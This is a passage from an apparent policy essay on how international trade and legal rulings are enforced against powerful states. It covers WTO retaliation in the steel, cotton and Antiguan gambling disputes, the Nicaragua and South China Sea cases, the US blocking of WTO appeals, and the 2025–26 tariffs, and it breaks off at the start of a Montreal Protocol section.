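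The rules also limit what the winner can target. It should first retaliate in the sector where it suffered the harm, and all goods count as one sector. If that is not "practicable or effective", it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. If that would not work and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement, which trade lawyers call cross-retaliation. For example, a state that lost sales of services because of a breach of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) might stop protecting the loser's copyrights under TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property.

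Antigua's gambling case went through every stage. The dates come from *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the case record of the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

| Stage | Time the rules allow | Antigua against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 60 days | Antigua asked for them on 21 March 2003 |
| Panel | 6 months, at most 9 | Set up on 21 July 2003, reported on 10 November 2004 after a pause for negotiations |
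| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 7 January to 7 April 2005 |
| Time to comply | Normally up to 15 months | Ended on 3 April 2006 |
| Panel on compliance | 90 days | Antigua asked for it on 6 July 2006, and it reported on 30 March 2007 |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days | 24 July to 21 December 2007 |

Antigua waited four years and nine months for an award. Even a case that keeps to the timetable can take just over two and a half years, with two months for talks, twelve for the panel and appeal, fifteen for compliance and two for arbitration. Arbitrators then normally count only future harm from the breach, so the winner never recovers what it lost in the meantime. A government can often protect an industry until the next election, comply afterwards and pay nothing. In the condition for compliance set out earlier, the state gains immediately from a breach, while its losses weigh less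 because they start years later.

### Steel, 2002–2003

On 20 March 2002 the United States raised tariffs on a wide range of imported steel for three years. It described the tariffs as safeguards, the temporary protection that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. More than 30 American steel companies had declared bankruptcy in the previous four years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*, President George W. Bush's advisers also saw a chance to win support among the country's roughly 150,000 steelworkers.

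The European response rested on a separate agreement on safeguards, though it is often cited as a success for Article 22. Under that agreement, a state that imposes a safeguard should offer other trade benefits in compensation. If it doesn't, the exporting states may withdraw equivalent benefits after notifying the WTO. They must wait three years if the safeguard is lawful and responds to an absolute rise in imports, but they need not wait if it is unlawful. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2002) argued along these lines that the American tariffs disturbed the balance of concessions between the two sides.

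The EU notified the WTO on 14 May and adopted its regulation on 13 June 2002. According to the EU statement in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*, the extra duties would start automatically five days after a WTO ruling against the United States and would apply to American exports worth $2,243 million. No arbitrator set that figure, which Mail & Guardian's *Bush scraps steel tariffs* (2003) and other press reports mistakenly described as $2.2 billion of tariffs. The duties themselves ranged from 8% to 100% and would have raised about €626 million. According to International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions*, this was no more than the United States was charging on European steel.

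The EU chose the goods with American elections in mind. Its list included Florida citrus, garments from the Carolinas and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Bush had won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000 and faced re-election in 2004. Gary Hufbauer, a trade economist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal*, thought the Europeans had tried to match products to Republican districts.

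The United States lost its appeal in November 2003, and the EU announced that its duties would begin by 15 December. On 4 December Bush ended the tariffs, 16 months ahead of schedule.

According to RFE/RL (2003), Bush's own explanation was that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed. The Nation's *Steeling for 2004* calculated that steel employment was still shrinking, at 32 times the rate for the whole economy. These job losses make Bush's claim less convincing, but they don't refute it, because the tariffs might have helped steelmakers to restructure while they shed workers. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, insisted that the decision was "independent" of politics and, in the same remarks, counted the absence of retaliation among its advantages.

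A better rival explanation is pressure from American manufacturers that used steel, though it doesn't explain the timing. The tariffs made them pay more for steel, and many were in states that Bush hoped to win, such as Michigan. Their complaints explain why he might have wanted to end the tariffs at some point, but they had been complaining for more than a year, and nothing in their position changed in the first week of December.

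The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation influenced Bush's decision to lift the tariffs. Under the ordinary procedure, the United States could have asked for up to 15 months to comply, from December 2003 until March 2005, when the tariffs were due to expire anyway. The safeguards agreement removed that delay, and Bush acted within days of the deadline. Most likely, domestic opposition had already made it doubtful that the tariffs were worth keeping, and the European retaliation list then made them not worth keeping. The only evidence is officials' statements and press analysis, so we cannot tell whether the list would have been enough without manufacturers' opposition.

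A later dispute suggests that retaliation won't always work. In 2018 the United States again raised tariffs on steel, and also on aluminium. The US government called them national security measures, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/724* (2018) treated them as safeguards, and that June the EU put extra duties on American goods such as motorcycles and bourbon. This time the president kept the tariffs on European steel, and they lasted until the two sides agreed in 2021 to replace them with quotas. The EU retaliated in much the same way as in the earlier steel dispute, but this US government valued its tariffs more.

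### Cotton, 2002–2014

Brazil complained in 2002 that American subsidies led farmers to grow too much cotton and so pushed down the world price. It won before a panel and on appeal. Congress repealed one subsidy in 2006 but kept others, and a second panel found this was not enough.

In August 2009 arbitrators put the harm to Brazil at $294.7 million a year. Brazil wanted to suspend American intellectual property rights because tariffs on American machinery or raw materials would hurt its own industry. The arbitrators allowed this only if the harm rose above $409.7 million (Townsend 2010, *Stretching the Dispute Settlement Understanding*). They reasoned that up to that amount Brazil could tax American consumer goods instead.

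The award set part of the sum by a formula tied to the export credit guarantees that the United States gave to foreign buyers. A fixed sum would have ruled out cross-retaliation, but newer data raised the total to about $829 million for 2010. Brazil announced tariffs on about $591 million of American goods. For the rest, it began consultations on suspending American patents and copyrights, which drew drug companies and film studios into the dispute.

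Writing that spring, Townsend argued that the threat would not persuade Congress to change the farm programmes. He also thought the arbitrators had read the rules too loosely. In his view, a state should be allowed to cross-retaliate only when it imports so little from the losing state that ordinary tariffs would be useless, and Brazil imported a great deal from the United States.

In April 2010, just before Brazil's tariffs were due to start, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and to change the terms of its export credit guarantees. Brazil held back its tariffs, and the United States continued most of the subsidies to its own cotton growers.

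The payments stopped in late 2013. A new farm law in 2014 replaced the main cotton subsidies with an insurance scheme, and the two governments settled that October. The United States paid a final $300 million and accepted tighter limits on its credit guarantees. Brazil dropped the case and promised not to challenge American cotton support under the new law while that law was in force.

Townsend was right that Congress would not rush to comply, but the threat had a large effect. The United States began paying within weeks of seeing Brazil's list, after ignoring the main part of the ruling for years. It paid less than a fifth of the value of the trade concessions Brazil could have withdrawn in 2010. Brazil may still have done better from the deal than from retaliating, because cash helped its growers and tariffs would have cost its consumers.

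### Online gambling, 2003 to the present

Antigua began to license online casinos in 1994. By 1999 it had 119 licensed operators with more than 3,000 employees, and in 2000 61% of the world's online gambling took place there, according to Lumsden's *Blowing The Dice*. Most of the customers were American. US prosecutors began arresting people who ran online gambling sites in 1998, and state officials pressed banks and payment companies to stop handling the bets. Antigua lost about 700 of the gambling jobs in 2001 and 2002.

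When the United States joined the GATS, it promised to open its market in "other recreational services". It later argued that it had never meant to include gambling, but the WTO's judges held that the promise covered it. They accepted that the American laws against remote betting protected public morals, but ruled against them on the narrower ground that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and American companies. Another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

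The United States could have complied by either stopping those bets or admitting Antiguan ones, but it did neither. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S* reported that Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put them at $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million, based on what Antigua would have earned if the United States had opened only remote betting on horse races, which would have been enough to comply.

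Antigua's economy produced little more than $1 billion a year when Lumsden wrote in 2017, so $21 million is a significant sum for the country, roughly 2% of national income. The American economy produced about $14.5 trillion in 2007, which works out to $21 million in less than a minute.

The arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights. It could allow people to copy and sell American films, music or software without permission, up to the annual limit. Antigua received formal authority to do this in January 2013, and its government insisted that it would be a lawful sanction, not piracy, according to IP-Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) found that Antigua still hadn't used the right, and Antigua has done little or nothing with it since.

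Meanwhile, the United States moved to change its commitments. The US Trade Representative's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007), issued on the day of the award, called the sum "not paramount" because the United States was already "clarifying" its commitments. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that Article XXI of the GATS lets a member withdraw a commitment but requires it to negotiate compensation with the members affected. Townsend notes that the EU obtained new trade concessions this way, although it had not brought the gambling case. Antigua, which had won the case, reached no agreement.

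In November 2016 the United States offered Antigua about $2 million, and Antigua refused, according to IP-Watch (2017). Two years later the American ambassador told the WTO that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and that the rules did not provide for monetary payments. An Antiguan official said in January 2025 that a settlement might take another generation (Jamaica Observer, 2025). In 2026 the Amsterdam News, a New York paper, put the unpaid sum at nearly $400 million.

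The arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold benefits worth up to $21 million a year, but they did not order the United States to pay anything. That last figure is therefore wrong, because it was calculated as if the award were a debt that grows each year. The American ambassador was right on this narrow legal point, but his government still had a legal duty to comply with the ruling, and compensation was only a way to make up for not complying.

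### Who bears the cost of retaliation

Nzelibe (2005), in *The Credibility Imperative*, argues that trade retaliation works through domestic lobbying. A government breaks the rules because an industry that fears imports has lobbied for protection. Foreign governments cannot easily punish that industry, so they threaten exporters in the same country, who then lobby their own politicians to comply. For example, if the EU threatens a duty on oranges in response to US steel tariffs, Florida orange growers have a reason to oppose those tariffs.

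Retaliation gives exporters a reason to lobby because it concentrates the loss on them. Consumers pay more under a steel tariff, but each loses little and few organise, whereas a company that stands to lose its European sales will hire lobbyists. Nzelibe thinks cash compensation would be a weaker remedy because it moves the cost from a few determined exporters to millions of taxpayers who hardly notice it. The cotton deal followed that pattern five years after he wrote. Once the Treasury was paying, the American companies on Brazil's retaliation list had no reason to fight the cotton subsidies.

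Like other sanctions, a retaliatory tariff hurts the country that imposes it. European shoppers would have paid more for American garments or bought something they liked less. Ali calls this "double injury", because a state that has already lost exports to another state's breach now harms its own consumers to respond.

Nzelibe argues that governments retaliate anyway because it can win them political support at home. A duty on American garments, for example, helps European garment makers, who will support the government for imposing it. A state with strong protectionist lobbies can therefore make a more believable threat than one committed to free trade. States without such lobbies can bluff, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much retaliation would hurt a government politically. The bluff fails once a state has gone years without using its authority to retaliate, because others can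 then see that retaliating would do the government too much political harm.

Small states face both problems. They buy too little from the United States for any American exporter to lobby over losing their business, and they depend heavily on American imports. Ecuador won the right to withdraw $202 million of benefits from the EU in a dispute over bananas but never used it. Antigua told the WTO that it could not restrict American services without harming itself. The United States is also Antigua's most important trading partner and has many other ways to put pressure on it. The Amsterdam News reports that recent American visa restrictions on Antiguans came during talks about whether Antigua would accept people deported from the United States.

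Cross-retaliation was supposed to help states like Antigua. Suspending copyright makes films and software cheaper at home, so it avoids the double injury, and it threatens some of the best-organised American industries. But someone has to run the scheme and track the value of what is copied, and other countries can still stop the copies at their borders. Foreign companies might also hesitate to invest in a country that had suspended their rights. For Antigua, $21 million a year may not have been worth those drawbacks and the anger of the United States.

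Richer states also hesitate to retaliate. Canada did not use its right to withhold C$344 million from Brazil over aircraft subsidies, partly because it doubted that retaliation would work. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, when they let the Netherlands limit its imports of American wheat flour, and the Dutch never imposed the limit. Ali cites the trade lawyer Robert Hudec's study of 139 GATT complaints up to 1989. The complaining state got full satisfaction in 60% of them and partial satisfaction in another 29%, although nobody had retaliated with GATT's approval. Ali concludes that states complied for other reasons, such as reputation or concessions elsewhere. However, the figures have the selection problem described earlier, since states may have brought mainly the complaints they expected to settle.

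Large economies have had mixed results when they carried out retaliation. The United States and Canada put 100% duties on selected European goods in 1999 over an EU ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. The EU kept the ban and in 2009 gave the United States a larger quota for other beef instead. In 2002, arbitrators allowed the EU to impose duties on $4.043 billion of American goods a year over a tax break for exporters. The EU began in March 2004 with low duties that rose every month, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. This is stronger evidence for retaliation than the steel case, because Congress changed the law after the duties had started to hurt. However, Congress phased out the benefits slowly and put other business tax cuts in the same bill.

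### Whether retaliation should force compliance or set a price

A government that knows in advance how much retaliation it will face can choose to accept it and keep its policy. Lawyers disagree about whether WTO law permits that choice.

The WTO text mostly favours compliance. Under Article 3.7, the first aim is usually to get the unlawful measure withdrawn, and retaliation is a "last resort". Under Article 22.1, neither retaliation nor compensation is preferable to full compliance. Nothing in these articles suggests that a state may permanently accept retaliation or pay compensation instead of complying.

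The limit on the amount of retaliation suggests that it is meant more to restore the balance of the original bargain than to force compliance. Townsend observes that if compliance were the only goal, the rules would let the winner retaliate as much as necessary to achieve it, but they tie the amount to the winner's loss. Each side gave the other some access to its market in return for access to the other's, and if one withdraws part of that access, the other may do the same. The United States made this argument in the cotton case, and warned that measures designed to force compliance would invite states to act disproportionately. Townsend also cites an economic version of the argument from Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes, in which a member may keep an unlawful measure if it is willing to compensate for the harm. That would be efficient when the state gains more from the measure than everyone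 else loses, and it resembles Downs's account of penalties that governments deliberately keep bearable.

Arbitrators have tried to serve both purposes. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that they treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but give more weight to rebalancing when they set its level. They have more flexibility in subsidy cases, because the agreement on subsidies permits "appropriate" countermeasures against the worst kinds. The two purposes are hard to combine because, as with countermeasures in general, retaliation that only matches the victim's loss may be too small to deter. The victim can partly make up for this by choosing targets where a modest amount of retaliation does a lot of political damage.

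On the better reading of the law, a losing state must comply, and retaliation doesn't release it from that duty. The price theory, under which a state may pay instead of complying, describes US behavior well on cotton, where the United States negotiated a price and paid it. It fits less well on steel, where the United States gave up the tariffs before paying anything.

The theory that remedies act as a price for breach fails for Antigua, because a price restores the balance only if the injured state can collect it, and each state has to do its own collecting. The United States has kept the benefit of its breach for two decades and lost almost nothing, while the EU received compensation when the United States withdrew the same promise.

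## Rulings that powerful states rejected or blocked

The United States never complied with the gambling ruling, but it argued its case before the WTO's judges and accepted that they could decide it. In the 1980s, by contrast, it withdrew from a case that Nicaragua had brought against it and ignored the judgment. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and calls the result void. Since December 2019, the United States has kept the WTO from deciding appeals, which affects every member, not just the winner of one case.

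### Nicaragua against the United States

In the early 1980s the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. American agents also mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. According to the court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges ordered the United States in May to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, and decided in November that they had jurisdiction.

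The American objection to jurisdiction had some merit. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a standing declaration of 1946. Nicaragua relied on a similar declaration of its own from 1929, but Nicaragua had never completed the ratification that was supposed to bring it into effect. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States had announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The judges held that this came too late, because the 1946 declaration promised six months' notice. They voted eleven to five that the declarations gave the court jurisdiction. A 1956 treaty of friendship between the two states provided another ground, and fifteen of the sixteen judges found jurisdiction on at least one of the two.

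On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice. That October it gave notice ending its 1946 declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Neither step stopped the case. The court's statute lets the judges settle disputes about their own jurisdiction and rule when one side stays away.

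On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken its duty not to intervene in another state's affairs by arming and training the contras, according to the court's press release. It also found that the United States had used force unlawfully, and rejected its defence that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours to defend themselves. The court held that the United States had to stop at once and pay reparation, in an amount the court would set later if the two sides could not agree.

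The judgment also dealt with countermeasures by states that were not directly injured. The judges held that if Nicaragua had armed rebels in El Salvador, as the United States claimed, only El Salvador could have responded with proportionate countermeasures. The United States could not take countermeasures on El Salvador's behalf, especially not by force.

Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for compliance. On 31 July 1986, eleven members voted in favour and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained, but the United States vetoed the draft resolution. In the meeting record of the UN Security Council (1986), the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, argued that the court had no proper basis for hearing the case. He also said that the draft treated a regional war as a dispute between two states and ignored Nicaragua's own attacks on its neighbours. The British ambassador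 partly agreed, noting that the judges themselves had recognised incursions from Nicaragua into neighbouring countries.

In October Nicaragua tried again under Article 94 of the UN Charter, which lets a state that has won at the ICJ turn to the Council. India's delegate thought this might be the first time any government had used the article. Walters replied that jurisdiction depends on consent, that 11 of the other 14 Council members did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and that American policy had "in no way changed" (UN Security Council, *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and sixteenth meeting*, 1986). Four days earlier President Ronald Reagan had signed a law that gave the contras another $100 million.

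The draft resolution called for full and immediate compliance, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. The United States vetoed it on 28 October. The vote was eleven to one with three abstentions, the same as in July, according to the UN's table of meetings. Six days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but which can only make recommendations, passed a similar text, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), by 94 votes to 3.

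A group of US citizens living in Nicaragua asked American courts to stop the aid, and in 1988 a federal appeals court refused. It held that in American law a later act of Congress overrides a treaty, and that Article 94 gives private persons no right to sue.

The compensation case continued without the United States, and Nicaragua filed its calculation of the amount owed in March 1988. Sojourners, an American Christian magazine critical of the war, put the figure at $17 billion. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out. The new president, Violeta Chamorro, needed American aid, and according to the magazine, the United States pressed her from the start to drop the case.

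In June 1990 the court asked both sides about a date for hearings. The United States did not answer, and Nicaragua asked for more time. Nicaragua gave up the claim on 12 September 1991, and the United States "welcomed" this, according to the order that closed the case, the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1991). *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017) records that Nicaragua's letter mentioned agreements with the United States to support Nicaragua's economic development. Aid arrived within days, so Nicaragua got something for its claim, though far less than $17 billion and with no admission of wrongdoing.

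The judgment had no clear effect on American conduct. The United States did not resume the mining, but the Senate had already condemned it in April 1984, before the court's first order. Congress refused further military aid to the contras in February 1988, after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran whose proceeds had helped fund the contras. The judgment gave opponents of the aid an argument, but they had others that mattered more to American voters.

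The United States suffered only minor diplomatic damage. No other Council member voted with it, and two allies, Denmark and Australia, voted against it, but no member imposed sanctions. The legal effect has lasted longer, because governments and courts still cite the judgment as a leading authority on when a state may use force to help another.

The United States also continued to use the court. In 1987 it sued Italy there over the treatment of an American-owned factory in Sicily, and it lost in 1989. So it still found the court useful for smaller disputes, and Nicaragua's case had not damaged the court's ability to hear them.

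### The Philippines against China

The South China Sea case began with a standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs and rocks off the Philippine coast that China has controlled since 2012. The Philippines began arbitration in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which both states belong. The convention requires its members to accept binding settlement of many disputes, so China had consented in advance. But in 2006 China had used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and historic title.

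The Philippines therefore asked which rights the convention gives any state in those waters, not who owned the islands or where to draw a boundary. China replied that the two kinds of question were inseparable, refused to take part, and declined to name an arbitrator. As the convention provides in such cases, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, named four of the five arbitrators. The Permanent Court of Arbitration only administered the proceedings, though press reports often use its name for the arbitrators.

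The arbitrators treated a paper China had published as its objection to jurisdiction, and accepted only part of it. On 12 July 2016 they ruled unanimously, and mostly for the Philippines. China had claimed historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, inside a "nine-dash line" on its maps. According to AP's *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (2026), the arbitrators found no legal basis for such rights beyond the zones the convention recognises. According to The Independent News' *Philippines marks 10 years since South China Sea ruling*, they also found that several disputed reefs and rocks were too small to generate the wide zones China claimed around them. They ruled that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, and that fishermen from several countries had traditional fishing rights at Scarborough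 Shoal, whoever owned the rocks.

China has never accepted the South China Sea arbitration. *Philippine side hypes up South China Sea arbitration again* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in June 2026 China's embassy in Manila repeated its claim that the arbitrators had abused the convention's procedures, misstated China's position and got both the facts and the law wrong. China's foreign ministry rejects any settlement of these disputes by third parties, according to Tibetan Review's *China trashes international law* (2026). The outlet campaigns against the Chinese government, but China has held that position for years. It is hard to reconcile with the convention, which lets the arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction.

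China's conduct at the shoal has depended more on its relations with the Philippines than on the award. In late 2016 a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside and sought Chinese investment, and the Chinese coast guard let Filipino boats fish near the shoal again. That access shrank as relations worsened. Two fishermen interviewed for *A decade after historic ruling, Philippine fishermen say driven away*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, last went there in 2022 and 2024. One of them, Henrilito Empoc, said Chinese crews used water cannon and cut anchor lines. He now drives a motorised tricycle taxi to supplement his income. China's embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

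In June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a finger in a clash with the Chinese coast guard at another reef, Second Thomas Shoal. China has since proposed a nature reserve at Scarborough, which the Philippines calls a pretext for occupation. In 2026 China made a small retreat when its floating barrier across the entrance to the lagoon disappeared after Philippine protests, but the fishermen still stay away.

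The award has had more effect on other governments. The United States had long avoided judging the merits of the claims, but in 2020 it adopted most of the arbitrators' conclusions as its own policy. Indonesia cited the award in a letter to the UN that year. Fourteen states called it "final, legally binding, and definitive" in the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026), and the EU also issued a statement for the anniversary.

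This support is weaker than it looks. Apart from the Philippines, no Southeast Asian state signed, although Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have rival claims in the same sea and would benefit if China complied. They are China's neighbours and trade heavily with it. The United States signed but has never joined the convention. Great powers also tend to favour compliance when a rival has lost. In the July 1986 debate on Nicaragua, China's delegate expressed hope that the United States would respect the court's ruling. In July 2025 the US secretary of state complained that China had "ignored the decision" (Rubio 2025, *On The 9th Anniversary Of The Philippines-China South China Sea Arbitral Tribunal*).

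The Philippines has expanded military cooperation with the United States, Japan and Australia, which is a strategic setback for China. Philippine officials credit the award with helping. Jay Batongbacal, a law of the sea specialist at the University of the Philippines, told Reuters that the country would not have gained so many partners without China's actions. These explanations can both be true, because the confrontations alarmed other governments and the award gave them a legal reason to side with the Philippines without having to say who owns the islands. So far China has judged the setback acceptable.

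### Russia and the Arctic Sunrise

Russia refused to take part in a similar case and later paid. In September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to board a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces seized their ship, the Arctic Sunrise, and detained the thirty people on it. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands could bring a claim under the convention the Philippines used against China.

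That November the tribunal in Hamburg ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on it in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia said it would not take part and did not formally comply. But its parliament passed an amnesty in December that covered the activists, and the ship was free to leave by the following summer. Arbitrators ruled for the Netherlands in 2015 and set damages of about €5.4 million in 2017. In 2019 Russia paid the Netherlands €2.7 million in a settlement, and the Dutch government passed the money on to Greenpeace.

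Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, never conceded that the arbitrators had jurisdiction, but it paid about half of what they awarded for its breach, although no one could have forced it to pay. The amount was trivial for Russia, the activists had long gone home, and paying required no change of policy. To comply with the ruling against it, China would have to give up its claim to most of the South China Sea. Guzman's account of reputation predicts this difference, since a state loses more trust by refusing an obligation that is easy to meet than by refusing a very burdensome one. An election abroad or a wish for calmer relations could also explain why Russia settled when it did, and its government has not given its reasons.

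### How the United States stopped WTO appeals

China and Russia could not prevent rulings by staying away from their cases, because someone else appointed the arbitrators they had declined to appoint. The United States had no way to shut down the ICJ, because the Security Council and the General Assembly elect its judges and the veto does not apply to those elections.

The WTO has a weakness that these courts lack. Its founders took away the losing state's power to block a ruling, but they required all members to agree on appointments to its appeals court, the Appellate Body. The body should have seven members, who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. Any government can therefore stop appeals by refusing every candidate until fewer than three members remain.

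The United States blocked the reappointment of one member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016, under President Barack Obama, and from 2017 it refused to fill any vacancy. On 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case, and that member's term ended in November 2020. Later administrations have also refused to fill vacancies.

In February 2020, the US Trade Representative published a long report explaining why the United States was blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The US objected that appeals often took far longer than the 90 days the rules allow, and that Appellate Body members went on hearing cases after their terms had ended. It also objected that they reviewed findings of fact, including findings about what American law meant, although appeals are limited to points of law. Its other complaint was that they treated their own earlier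 decisions as precedents, which no WTO agreement tells them to do.

The most serious complaint was that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments never accepted. The usual example is "zeroing", an American method of calculating the extra duty on goods that a foreign company sells too cheaply abroad. Suppose a company makes two equal sales to the United States, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above. The differences average to zero. With zeroing, officials count the second difference as zero, so the average comes to $5 below the home price and the company owes a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the method. The United States replied that negotiators had never agreed to ban zeroing and that it would not have signed if they had.

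Other governments shared some of these complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador drafted principles that would have reaffirmed the 90-day limit and said that rulings create no binding precedent. The United States thought this inadequate, because the existing rules already said much the same and the Appellate Body had not followed them. This objection is reasonable, but the United States has not proposed a detailed reform that would lead it to lift the block, and the block protects it from losing appeals.

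### Appeals that nobody can hear

A state that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, although nobody can decide the appeal. WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without adoption there is no deadline to comply and no right to retaliate, so the case stops. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void".

Within days of the WTO Appellate Body's shutdown in December 2019, the United States blocked a panel ruling in a steel dispute with India by appealing to the body, which could no longer hear cases. It did so again in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. Indonesia used the same method when it lost to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States caused the shutdown by blocking the appointment of new judges, but any member can now use such an appeal to block a ruling, including one the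 United States has won. The shutdown therefore did wider damage than defiance of a single ruling, which harms the state that won it, because it let the losing state in any dispute keep a panel ruling from becoming binding.

In April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil, Australia and others set up a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's rules already let two members settle a dispute by arbitration, and MPIA members promise in advance to use this in place of an appeal. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear the case, and both sides must accept the award. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. The arrangement now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU state, but neither the United States nor India belongs to it.

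Few cases have reached an MPIA award. In the first award, in 2022, Colombia lost most of its appeal over duties on frozen fries from Europe. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled for the EU in a dispute with China over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing in other countries.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI agreement would bind only the United States, because American courts make it obey treaties, while China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent enforcement. China's conduct in the South China Sea supports part of this. But China also joined an appeals system that the United States refuses to join, and it has lost there. And American courts did not make the United States obey the ICJ over Nicaragua. Both powers accept judges where they expect to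 gain from having them and reject them on matters they consider vital, so their records are too similar to support the argument.

In 2021 the EU also changed its law so that it can retaliate without a final ruling. It can do so when a state loses before a WTO panel, refuses arbitration, and appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This brings back the unilateral retaliation that the WTO was meant to replace, although the EU limits it to cases where a panel has found a breach.

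### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump put a tariff of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country and announced much higher rates for dozens of them. WTO members promise to keep most tariffs below agreed ceilings and to charge all other members the same rate. The new tariffs broke both promises unless an exception applied. The United States declared its trade deficits a national emergency and blamed them on foreign barriers and subsidies that WTO rules had failed to stop. It also argued that each member judges its own security needs, so no panel may review that judgment. WTO panels have rejected that argument since 2019, but because appeals are blocked, the United States does not have to accept their view.

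China answered within days, without waiting for a ruling. The two sides raised their duties in turn until the main American rate was 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. China also began to require licences to export several rare earths, which are metals used in motors and weapons. Some American and European carmakers soon had to stop production lines. In May both sides cut their duties by 115 percentage points. When China announced wider controls in October, Trump threatened another 100% tariff, but within weeks the two countries agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the new controls, and the United States halved one of its tariffs.

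The EU prepared duties on €93 billion of American goods and then suspended them. In July 2025 it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports to the United States and promised to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Its trade commissioner said the deal was also about security and Ukraine, where Europe depended on American help. Brazil faced a 50% American tariff on many goods and filed a complaint at the WTO, which brought no quick relief.

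China fared better than the EU, although the EU buys more from the United States. China could withhold something American factories could not replace quickly, and it did not depend on the United States for its defence. In terms of the compliance condition set out earlier, China could impose a large L and was willing to accept the resulting harm to itself. WTO law played little part in the result. On the usual reading, China's own retaliation broke the rule against acting without authorisation.

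The system did not collapse, though, and most other members did not raise tariffs on one another in response. The WTO's secretariat estimated in 2025 that about 72% of world trade in goods still took place on the WTO's ordinary terms, down from about 80%. Governments seem to have kept following the rules with each other because the rules remained useful, even after the largest importer stopped.

The most serious legal defeat for the tariffs came from an American court. Importers and several US states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs. Within days he replaced them with a temporary tariff under another law, and the steel tariffs, which rest on a third law, stayed in place. The judges were interpreting an act of Congress, not a treaty. The importers could not have relied on WTO rules, because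 Congress barred private parties from suing under the WTO agreements when it approved them in 1994.

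## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits that made joining worthwhile

WTO members retaliate only after a breach, and a member that wins its case has to decide whether retaliating is worth the harm to itself. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, instead obliges all its parties to restrict trade with states that stay outside, although those states have broken no promise. Every state has now joined.

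### Why outsiders could have ruined the treaty

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. They do the same harm wherever they escape, so each state benefits from other states' cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

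A treaty that only some states joined could also move production instead of reducing it, which economists call leakage. If American and European factories made fewer CFCs, the price would rise, and a factory in a state outside the treaty could take over their customers. Ozone loss could then continue much as before, even if every party kept its promises.

The 1987 text required rich states to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the century. The parties later added more chemicals, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward, requiring rich states to stop producing CFCs for almost all uses by 1996.

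### Limits on trade with non-parties

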